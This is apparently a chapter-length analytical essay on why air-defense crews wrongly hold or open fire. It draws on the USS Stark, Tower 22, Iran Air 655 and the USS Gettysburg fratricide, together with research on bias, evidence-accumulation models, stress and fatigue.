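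The crew knew about the aircraft well in advance. A US surveillance plane had been tracking it. Other American forces had identified it as Iraqi and reported that its flight pattern matched an attack on shipping. At about 8:15 p.m. the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the officer in charge of the combat center to watch it closely. The frigate's own radar detected it at about 9:01.

At 9:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked for permission to radio a standard warning. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, answered, "No, wait." At 9:05 the aircraft turned toward the ship from about 32 miles, and nobody in the combat center noticed. Moncrief saw the turn at 9:07, the same minute the pilot launched the first missile. He had the captain called and the warning sent. The first radio call went out at 9:08, and the first missile hit at 9:09.

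Holding fire at 9:03 was reasonable. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months, according to a 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, and had never attacked an American warship. With that record, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible attack rate at about 1 in 110 missions. At that rate, the firing rule would favor shooting only if wrongly holding fire were more than a hundred times as bad as wrongly firing. The article describes Iraq as practically an ally, so shooting down one of its aircraft would have been a serious matter.

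In February a briefer had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. The clean record with American warships understated that danger, because the same 330 missions had struck 40 ships, about one for every eight missions. Knowing that the aircraft was Iraqi did not rule out a pilot who would fire at any ship on his radar without checking whose it was.

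The case against the Stark's crew rests mainly on the steps short of firing that it failed to take. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had met a similar aircraft. When the aircraft came within 39 miles, the Coontz's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so its weapons could aim at it, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Iraqi pilot never turned toward the ship, and nobody fired. The Stark's orders called for graduated steps like these and included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

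On the Stark, by contrast, the weapons control console was unmanned, and the sailor who operated the close-in defensive gun had gone to the toilet. The gun stayed in standby. The executive officer was in the combat center for the last five minutes on an administrative errand and never asked what was happening. By the time anyone suspected an attack, the crew had lost most of its means of defense.

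Brindel later blamed the equipment, writing that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that Sharp had concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without its taking the first hit. Brindel's complaint has some merit regarding the missiles, since the Naval Institute article calls it unclear whether the sensors gave timely warning of them and notes that they may have arrived near the edge of the gun's blind zone. But the radar tracked the aircraft continuously for eight minutes, so anyone watching could have seen it turn.

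One operator had also switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles. He said it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. The alarm was set to miss as few missiles as possible, and since real missiles were so rare, nearly every alarm was false. Because he had switched it off, it gave no warning on the one night it was needed.

Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but both received reprimands instead and left the Navy. The attack was still a vivid example of wrongly holding fire when the Vincennes sailed into the same waters the following year.

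### Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two unnamed officials who said the crew may have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning at the same time. That would have made the attack a clear case of misidentification.

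About a week after the first explanation, officials familiar with the military's initial assessment said the crew had probably never detected the drone, because it flew so low. The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* pointed out that this appeared to undermine the earlier account.

The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, does not fully support either version. At 5:31 a.m. the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south while the watch team and its main camera were following the American drone as it landed. Team members told investigators that they had not seen an attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat, and the explosion came four minutes later. The American drone apparently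 contributed by holding the crew's attention rather than by causing them to confuse the two drones. Investigators thought the attackers might have timed the strike to coincide with a landing.

The base rate again gave some reason for calm. Of 168 attacks on US troops in the region since the previous October, 67 were in Iraq, 100 in Syria and only one, the attack on Tower 22, in Jordan, according to Military Times' *After Jordan attack, Pentagon weighs options to bolster base security* (2024). Commanders had rated the base as relatively low-risk. But the crew had more specific evidence that night. About 90 minutes before the strike, it received a report that militias had discussed attacking US forces in the area, and the base's second-in-command told the crew to stay vigilant. Soldiers had also seen small reconnaissance drones nearby for weeks.

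Tower 22 had jammers but nothing that could shoot a drone down. Army Central, the command responsible for the region, had turned down requests for such a weapon and for a better radar. The crew's most useful option was therefore to order everyone into the bunkers. A false alarm would only have woken some 350 people, while four minutes' warning might have prevented deaths, so the threshold for sounding the alarm should have been very low.

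False alarms do harm when they come every night. Investigators listed "cumulative exhaustion" among the night crew as a factor, and more alarms would not have reduced it. At Port Shuaiba, soldiers had taken shelter repeatedly overnight, and the drone struck as they came out after an all-clear. Even so, one alarm would have been easy to justify on a night with a specific warning and an unexplained radar contact.

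Investigators blamed the crew for its "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", which fits the definition of a judgment failure if the contact was as visible as they concluded. They also found that the crew had poor drills and was unclear about who did what. The Army thought an attack was most likely during the night shift, but an enlisted soldier, not an officer, led that shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

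### The pull toward doing nothing

People may also hold fire because they find it easier to live with harm they fail to prevent than with harm they cause. Psychologists call this omission bias when it leads people to allow the greater harm. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about a hypothetical vaccine that could kill a child. Many were reluctant to use it even when the disease was much more likely than the vaccine to kill the child.

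A second result in that study is closer to the gray zone. Ritov and Baron told some participants that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, and that no test could show which children belonged to it. The overall chance of death was the same as before, but people became even less willing to vaccinate. Knowing that an important fact was missing seems to have put them off, although they had no way to find it out. A captain might hold fire for the same reason when a contact's identity can't be known until it is too late. However, the participants were answering questions about vaccines, and a captain who may be facing an incoming missile has reasons for fear that they lacked.

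It is also harder to call restraint a bias in a force decision than in a question about vaccines. Many people believe that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from doing so, and law and diplomacy often treat the two differently. A captain who believes this can consistently include it in F and hold fire even when the probability of hostility is higher. The captain is biased if, after giving the two errors their proper weight, he or she still leans further toward inaction. An observer who does not know the captain's weights will struggle to tell whether the restraint comes from principle or bias.

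Neil Shortland and Laurence Alison, psychologists who study decisions in war and emergencies, have examined a different problem, which they call decision inertia. A person facing only bad options keeps going over them without learning anything new, and so fails to commit to any of them. *Conflict* (2019), which they wrote with Joseph Moran, draws on interviews with soldiers about these "least-worst" decisions. Such interviews can show that soldiers recognize the experience and can describe how it felt, but not how often inertia occurs, because the answers depend on memory and on which decisions the researchers ask about.

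Neither idea explains the Stark or Tower 22 particularly well, because both assume that the person knows there is a hard choice to make. Moncrief's "No, wait" comes closest to fitting, but he seems to have expected the aircraft to fly past, not to have agonized over whether to shoot it. The crew at Tower 22 never treated the object as something that called for a decision. Training people to choose between bad options would have done little for either crew until someone recognized the threat. Inertia is a more plausible danger for the captain in the earlier example, who knows for five minutes that a silent drone is approaching.

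The firing rule can be extended to show when waiting is the best choice. Suppose the captain puts the chance of hostility at 30% and assigns a loss of 100 to either error. Firing now has an expected loss of 70, and holding fire throughout has one of 30. If another minute of watching would settle the question but create a 20% chance of responding too late to a real attack, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6. If the minute would bring no new evidence, waiting only gives a possible attacker more time. Moncrief's decision to wait would have been easier to defend if someone on the Stark had been watching for the aircraft to turn.

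## How expectations fill gaps in the evidence

The officer in charge of the Stark's combat center seems to have expected the Iraqi jet to fly past, as hundreds had before it, and nobody there noticed for two minutes that it had turned toward the ship. Crews need such expectations, because experienced people rely on them to decide in time.

### Recognition and story building

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognized a fire as a familiar type, and a suitable action came to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

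In his model, people who recognize a situation know which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what action usually works and what should happen next. If they have time, they imagine carrying out the action, adjust it if they foresee a problem, and consider another only if they can't make the first one work. Their expectations also help them notice mistakes. A commander who expects a fire to die down but sees it keep growing has probably misread it and needs to look again.

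In *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) found that naval officers usually recognized what to do and rarely weighed one option against another. In a 1993 analysis, Kaempf and two colleagues distinguished two ways in which a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer work out what is going on. They either compare events with situations they have met before (feature matching) or construct a new explanation for what they see (story building). Feature matching accounted for 87% of the exchanges of information the officers used to assess the situation, and story building for 12%. These figures don't measure how often the officers' assessments were right.

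Shattuck and Lewis Miller point out that researchers in this field, naturalistic decision-making, have concentrated on people and written little about the technology they use. This gap is serious for warships, where officers mostly match features that a console has selected for them.

Feature matching usually works because features tend to go together. Most airliners follow a published route, climb steadily after takeoff and send a civilian code, so an officer who has confirmed two of these can often assume the third. Feature matching works best for people who soon find out whether they were right, as fire commanders do. Crews in the gray zone often don't get that feedback. If an aircraft turns away after a warning, the crew may never learn whether it was an attacker or an airliner.

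The method fails when the available features fit more than one explanation. Suppose four in five attackers ignore radio calls, and so do four in five airliners. Silence then matches the crew's picture of an attack, but it doesn't make an attack any more likely. Several such cues can look like a convincing pattern without changing the odds of an attack. The crew's conclusion then depends almost entirely on what it expected beforehand.

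### Selective search and scenario fulfillment

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and neglect evidence that might contradict it. An operator who suspects that an aircraft is a fighter might check for a military code but not check the airline timetable. The operator could then misidentify the aircraft even if everything he or she read was accurate.

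In scenario fulfillment, a person perceives information as fitting the expected script even when it doesn't. An operator who expects an attack might look at a rising altitude and report a falling one. Telling this operator to look for contrary evidence would not help much, because the operator is already looking at that evidence and misreading it. A second person who reads the same number independently might catch the mistake.

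The two can occur together, and both differ from correctly perceiving a contrary fact and then explaining it away. Investigators can seldom tell them apart afterwards, because they need to know both what was on the screen and what the operator believed. In the case that made scenario fulfillment well known, the ship's computers had recorded much of that information.

### Iran Air flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. His superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added their own opinions, which sometimes conflict with his.

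The crew had good reason to expect trouble. Headquarters had warned of Iranian retaliation for recent Iraqi attacks, possibly over the July 4 weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a battle with American forces in April.

Recent encounters also suggested that an unidentified aircraft would be military. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. This was a misleading base rate, since crews presumably challenged the aircraft that already worried them. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day alone.

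At 6:15 GMT the Vincennes' helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at it. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed in on the boats and opened fire at 6:43. The airliner took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a route toward the fight. The table shows its flight as recorded on the tapes alongside events in the combat center, with distances in nautical miles.

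| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded altitude | In the Vincennes' combat center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles | Near the ground | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:48 | 44 miles | 2,500 feet | Several operators are following the track |
| 6:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 6:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's guns jams |
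| 6:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer says it may be an airliner |
| 6:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 6:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Shortly afterwards, a petty officer begins reporting a descent |
| 6:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

The airliner had been climbing for its whole flight when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship. Captain Will Rogers had decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. During that time, his ship was making a hard turn at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and books and loose equipment were falling off the consoles.

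The identification supervisor sensibly began by checking the airline timetable when the contact appeared. He then queried it with an IFF set that received replies from one selected area, which did not move with the aircraft. He left that area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, and the set picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty attributes the code to a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions.

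The airliner sent only a civilian-type code, 6760, throughout the flight. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the command team, checked the aircraft's code again after the F-14 report and received only this type, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. He had run a test that could have counted against his belief, so this was not selective search. He also had some grounds for discounting the result, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and flew along airline routes.

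The airliner's silence was weak evidence of hostility, though Rogers listed it among his reasons for firing. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, the last of which came from another ship. Some of the military warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14" or "Iranian fighter". Fogarty thought the airline's pilot was probably too busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the civilian distress frequency. He also found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

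In the last half minute or so before the decision, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that stress and his certainty that the aircraft was an F-14 had led him to distort the data unconsciously, which they called scenario fulfillment. Their wording was cautious, and they arrived after the formal hearings had ended, so their account is an expert interpretation rather than a finding from the tapes.

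Fogarty also offers a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have confused altitude with distance, or may have read out only distances, which others took for altitudes. When the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at about 12,000 feet, so the two numbers looked alike, but the distance was falling while the altitude was rising. Crist says that the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would get by reading miles as thousands of feet. The petty officer also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but it was then at almost 13,000 feet.

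The confusion of numbers fits these details better than a general tendency to see an attack does. Expectation may still have played a part, because someone expecting an airliner to climb would have been more likely to question a sudden dive.

Other crew members also remembered a descent, but their memories are poor evidence that they saw one. Several recalled 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories, that of the air controllers' supervisor, to the aircraft's real altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. Crowe doubted that the watchstanders who supported the petty officer had reached their conclusions independently. If they had repeated what they heard, four matching accounts were only slightly better evidence than one.

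### What Aegis showed

Some accounts, such as Montgomery's, credit the ship's Aegis system with identifying the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home* makes the narrower claim that the crew misinterpreted data on altitude, speed and bearing.

The investigation supports the narrower version, at least on altitude. Aegis recorded the correct altitude, course, speed and civilian-type code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its radar operators could not judge the size of a contact, and Crowe noted that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The code did not show that the aircraft was civilian either, because any aircraft can send codes of that type. The crew wrongly labeled the track, first as "unknown, assumed enemy" and then as "F-14".

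Knowing the correct speed would not have helped the crew much either. The newspaper describes the airliner as flying slowly, but the tapes show about 380 knots at the end. According to Fogarty, a climbing Airbus normally flies at 350 to 370 knots, which overlaps with the 350 to 400 knots of an Iranian F-14 on patrol. The steady climb was far more informative, and he calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

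Fogarty and Crowe were among those who blamed the display, although both also said that Aegis had worked as designed. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small console display and remember the previous reading. Crowe wanted the large screens to show "ascending" or "descending", and thought captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF set's listening area follow the selected aircraft.

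The screen also misrepresented the air route, showing a 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line slightly west of its true center. The airliner was well inside the route, a little over 3 miles from the center. Rogers nevertheless took its position as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had seen stayed on the centerline.

### The same aircraft from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had no Aegis system, tracked the airliner too. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the frigate's captain, David Carlson, heard that the contact was an F-14. He had his crew warn it by radio and then point a missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter with a warning receiver react. The aircraft did not react, gave off no F-14 radar signals and kept climbing, so he concluded that it was an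 airliner.

The Vincennes' crew had much of the same evidence and interpreted it differently. Its officers also got permission to aim a fire-control radar at the aircraft. One person remembered the aircraft appearing to veer toward the Montgomery afterwards, but its recorded course hardly changed in the last two minutes. Rogers, too, noticed the lack of radar signals, and Crist says this was why he held fire at 20 miles. Rogers later discounted it because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. He was right about that, but he was then no longer treating the missing signals as evidence that the aircraft might not be an F-14.

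Carlson's recorded testimony is more limited than the Navy's history suggests. The Fogarty report records that he judged the aircraft "a non-threat", partly because its course would not bring it close to the Sides and partly because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Both reasons would have applied to a real F-14. Two of his crew did recognize a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and they said they told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. These witnesses all testified after the aircraft was known to be an airliner, which may have made their earlier judgments seem clearer.

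The comparison still shows that crews could reach different conclusions about an aircraft labeled an F-14. But it can't isolate the effect of expectation, because too much else differed. The Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying toward it. The ship's operators reported a civilian-type code and no military one. A mistake by Carlson would also have put his own ship at less risk, since a real attack would probably have hit another ship.

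### Rival explanations

Team communication explains much of how the false reports reached the captain. Many of the crew had joined an internal voice circuit meant for a few coordinators, and it was so busy that people struggled to pass on information. When an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody seems to have followed it up.

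Rogers had also reorganized the watch so that he could rely on one trusted air-warfare adviser, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. Lustig also had to relay reports to headquarters by radio, which left him less time to assess the aircraft. An inexperienced officer filled the post that normally provided a second check, and the petty officer who reported the descent took on an informal leading role.

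Crist faulted the adviser for passing on the report of a descent without checking the console in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said of the people who had reported the descent. Crist issued him a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn, as Crowe had recommended. The information needed to correct the report was readily available, so the decision was a judgment failure, though mainly by the crew rather than Rogers.

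Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the case as harm from a bias against automation. That description fits the adviser, who trusted people over his console, but not the F-14 label, which began when an operator believed a machine's reading and attached it to the wrong aircraft. Whether the airliner would have survived if the crew had trusted Aegis is a separate question.

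Interface design accounts for the false military code, since an operator with no expectations about the contact could have made the same mistake. Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight, and at 6:52 an operator who called up the old number got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots. Fogarty does not connect the two speeds, and he ruled out one kind of track mix-up, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

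Expectation therefore better explains why the errors went uncorrected than how they arose. The equipment probably produced the false code, and the mistaken report of a descent may have come from confusing numbers. Both errors fit the attack the crew feared, and the people who could have checked them saw no reason to. Poor communication and a display that did not show altitude made checking harder, but the adviser had the correct number in front of him and did not look at it.

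The captain's aggressiveness may explain why the Vincennes was in a gunfight. Carlson later wrote that other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* recounts a confrontation with an Iranian warship a month earlier, in which headquarters ordered the Vincennes to back off and just observe. Rogers gave a different date for the incident and portrayed himself as cautious. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, according to a less redacted copy of Fogarty's investigation report. Another released version omits this finding.

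A more cautious captain might have avoided the gunboats and much of the noise, distraction and fear of a coordinated attack. But aggressiveness doesn't explain why petty officers misreported a code and an altitude. It also fits poorly with how Rogers treated the aircraft. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if it ignored warnings, and his adviser urged him to, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away. An aggressive captain needs less evidence before shooting, but the errors in the combat center made the evidence look stronger than it was.

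Crowe argued that none of these errors was decisive. Without the F-14 report, he wrote, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that the descent report was decisive, though Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". At a news conference, Crowe said Rogers felt he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight and never got it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

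The crew had not invented that standard, which presumed the airliner was hostile until shown otherwise. The less redacted copy of Fogarty's report includes Crist's order to correct guidance under which ships labeled "all" tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". If Crowe was right, the most important expectation was already in the ship's instructions before the airliner took off, and even a crew that read every number correctly might have fired.

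## What time pressure, stress and fatigue do to identification

Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to judge whether the airliner was a threat, and two Navy medical specialists suspected that stress had distorted a petty officer's reading of its altitude. Accident reports tend to list time pressure, stress and fatigue together because crews usually suffer from them together. They need separate treatment because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, a crew given more time to decide may still be frightened or short of sleep.

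### Deciding on less evidence

Signal detection theory treats the evidence about a contact as complete when the crew judges it. Evidence-accumulation models also describe how that evidence builds up over time. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the best-known version in 1978 to explain how people retrieve memories, and researchers have since applied it to many kinds of quick decisions.

Imagine that an operator keeps a running tally, which starts at zero. Signs that the contact is hostile push the tally up, and signs that it is harmless push it down. The operator decides "hostile" if the tally reaches an upper bound, a, and "harmless" if it reaches a lower bound, −a. On average the tally drifts toward the correct answer at a rate v, but noise jolts it in both directions, so it sometimes reaches the wrong bound first. The rate v measures how good the evidence is, and the bound a measures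 how much of it the operator demands. With the noise set to 1 and no initial leaning toward either answer,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. Ambiguous evidence lowers v, and haste lowers a. The times below are in the model's own units, not seconds.

| Condition | v | a | Correct decisions | Mean time |
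|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence, no hurry | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Haste | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Ambiguous evidence and haste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |

Ambiguity and haste reduce accuracy equally here, but ambiguity also makes the decision slower. A fixed deadline will therefore cut off more decisions about ambiguous contacts before the operator has reached a bound. With evidence half as good, the operator has to double the bound to get back to 88% accuracy. The mean decision time then rises to 3.05, four times what it was with clear evidence, and a crew that may be under missile attack seldom has that long.

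This gives Montgomery's claim some support, but only for errors in general, because an operator who is right 73% of the time may be making the best possible use of poor evidence.

In the model, an operator who has heard that an attack is coming starts with the tally partway to the "hostile" bound. If it starts at 0.5, with the original bound and clear evidence, the operator will call 36% of harmless contacts hostile, up from 12%, and 3% of attackers harmless, down from 12%. If a deadline also halves the bound to 0.5, the tally is at the bound before any evidence arrives, and the operator will fire on whatever appears.

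More time helps only if the evidence favors the correct answer. A faulty sensor that makes a harmless contact look hostile turns v negative. At v = −1 and a = 1, the operator is right only 12% of the time. A hastier operator, with a bound of 0.5, is right 27% of the time because less bad evidence accumulates before the decision. The model works best for one person judging one picture in a second or two. A ship's crew takes minutes, and its evidence arrives in batches from several people, so the percentages illustrate how the factors interact and don't predict anyone's error rate.

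Two small experiments with a simulated weapon show the same trade between speed and accuracy. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), Wilson, Head and colleagues gave participants an infrared gun and had them confront research assistants who played friends or foes. Participants who shot foes faster also shot more friends, and people shot more friends when most of the figures they met were foes. The researchers attributed this to a failure of response inhibition, the ability to stop an action already begun or about to begin. After a run of foes, participants had got used to firing, and some could not stop in time when a friend appeared.

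A missile launch requires several people to act, so one person pulling a trigger is a poor model of it. But after a crew has shot down several drones in one night, its members may announce, confirm and approve the next engagement partly out of habit.

### Attention and memory under threat

In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that people use fewer cues as they become more emotionally aroused, and that they drop the peripheral ones first. This can initially improve performance, because many peripheral cues are distractions, but performance suffers once people start to drop cues they need.

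An air-defense operator under threat might therefore track a contact's range and speed very well while forgetting the airline timetable. But the theory doesn't specify which cues are peripheral. An investigator can nearly always find something a crew overlooked and call it peripheral afterwards, so an accident can seldom count as evidence against the theory.

The evidence that stress impairs working memory is firmer. Working memory holds a few items for some seconds while a person uses them. An operator on the Vincennes needed it to compare one altitude reading with the next. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled the results of laboratory experiments. Stress impaired working memory and made people worse at switching between tasks or rules. But it tended to improve response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, which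 doesn't fit the common assumption that frightened people cannot stop themselves from firing. Laboratory stress is mild, though, and typically comes from giving a speech or holding a hand in icy water.

*Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) tested a task closer to a decision to use force. Thirty-six police officers watched videos of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. A cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at the officers was switched on in the high-anxiety condition and off in the low-anxiety condition. When it was on, officers shot more of the surrendering suspects. They also reacted faster to armed suspects, though their aim was worse.

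The officers looked at the same places in both conditions, so narrowed attention doesn't explain the extra shootings. Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them. In the accumulation model, this resembles starting the tally closer to "hostile".

Some of the effect in this experiment may have been a sensible response to the cannon rather than impaired judgment. The cannon made it painful to hold fire against a gunman but added no penalty for shooting someone who was surrendering, so an officer who wanted to avoid being hurt had a reason to shoot more readily. The decision threshold should fall when wrongly holding fire has worse consequences.

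An experiment with soldiers partly meets this objection. In *Different Profiles of Decision Making and Physiology under Varying Levels of Stress in Trained Military Personnel* (2018), Gamble, Vettel and colleagues had 26 servicemen distinguish friends from foes. In the high-stress condition, the men received an electric shock if they shot a friend or failed to shoot a foe. In the low-stress condition, either mistake produced only a vibration. The threat of shock made the men shoot more friends, although the shock punished both errors. The finding is tentative because the sample was small, and an electric shock is much less threatening than a missile.

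Much stronger stress can badly impair identification. Charles Morgan and colleagues (2004) studied about 500 American service members who went through a mock prison camp at a military survival school. A day after their release, the trainees tried to identify an interrogator they had faced for more than half an hour. In a live line-up, about 62% succeeded after a low-stress interrogation, compared with about 30% after one that involved physical confrontation. The task tested memory for a face, so the result is weak evidence about reading a radar display. It is relevant to the inquiries that follow a shootdown, which depend heavily on what frightened people remember.

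Stress can also make crew members less likely to check one another's work. In *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?*, Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) gave teams of Navy personnel a simulated naval decision task. Under stress, team members thought less about the team and more about their own tasks, and the teams performed worse. On a warship, operators under stress might each do their own job competently but fail to question a colleague's mistake.

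### Long watches and lost sleep

Fatigue can come from too little sleep, hard mental work or watching a screen for a long time. Norman Mackworth studied the effects of prolonged watching for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts. In an experiment published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour watch.

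Missed signals of this sort lead to wrong restraint, as perhaps at Tower 22, where investigators listed the night crew's exhaustion as a factor.

Fatigue makes a lookout more likely to miss an attack, but it makes a shooter more likely to hit the wrong target. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (2017), Head, Tenan and colleagues tested 20 trained infantry soldiers with live ammunition, once after a mentally tiring task and once after an easy one. When tired, the soldiers aimed just as well and were not detectably worse at engaging the targets they were supposed to hit, but they were worse at withholding fire from the ones they were supposed to spare.

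In *Sleep Restriction and Cognitive Load Affect Performance on a Simulated Marksmanship Task* (2019), Smith, Cooper and colleagues allowed active-duty soldiers only two hours of sleep a day for three days. The soldiers' aim again held steady, but they responded more slowly and became worse at telling friend from foe when the task was mentally demanding. Yet they believed they were performing as well as before. A sleep-deprived operator who tells his captain he is fit to stand watch may therefore sincerely believe it and be wrong.

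The accumulation model may explain why sleepy people misidentify targets. In *Sleep Deprivation and Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, Johnson, Stepan and colleagues (2021) fitted it to results from a computer shooting task. Sleep-deprived participants made more errors and shot more unarmed people. In the fitted model, this was because they extracted information from the images less well (a lower v) rather than because of less caution. Caffeine did make people less cautious. If sleep loss affects ships' crews in the same way, telling a tired operator to be careful will help only when there is time to gather more evidence.

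Tired teams may also stop doing the background work needed to identify their targets. Gregory Belenky, a US Army sleep researcher, described an earlier simulation in which artillery teams worked around the clock. While they were fresh, they plotted each target on a map and refused a request to fire on a hospital. After about a day without sleep, they could still calculate range and bearing, but they had stopped updating the map. They could still have recognized a hospital, but without plotting the targets they didn't know what they were firing on, and they fired on whatever they were given.

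### USS Gettysburg

At about 23:25 GMT on December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It was already December 22 there, the date most accounts use. The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile struck it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025, according to Marine Corps Times.

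The carrier's strike group was in open combat with the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, so this was not a gray-zone operation. But it is one of the few recent cases in which investigators examined time pressure, equipment and the crew's condition together.

The Gettysburg was responsible for air and missile defense for the whole group. It had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refueling ships had cut a 10-day joint training voyage to two days. One strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

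That evening the group carried out its first strike on the Houthis. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, writes that the cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some strike jets to air defense, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. An official told TWZ that the group destroyed two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones in the hours before the shootdown.

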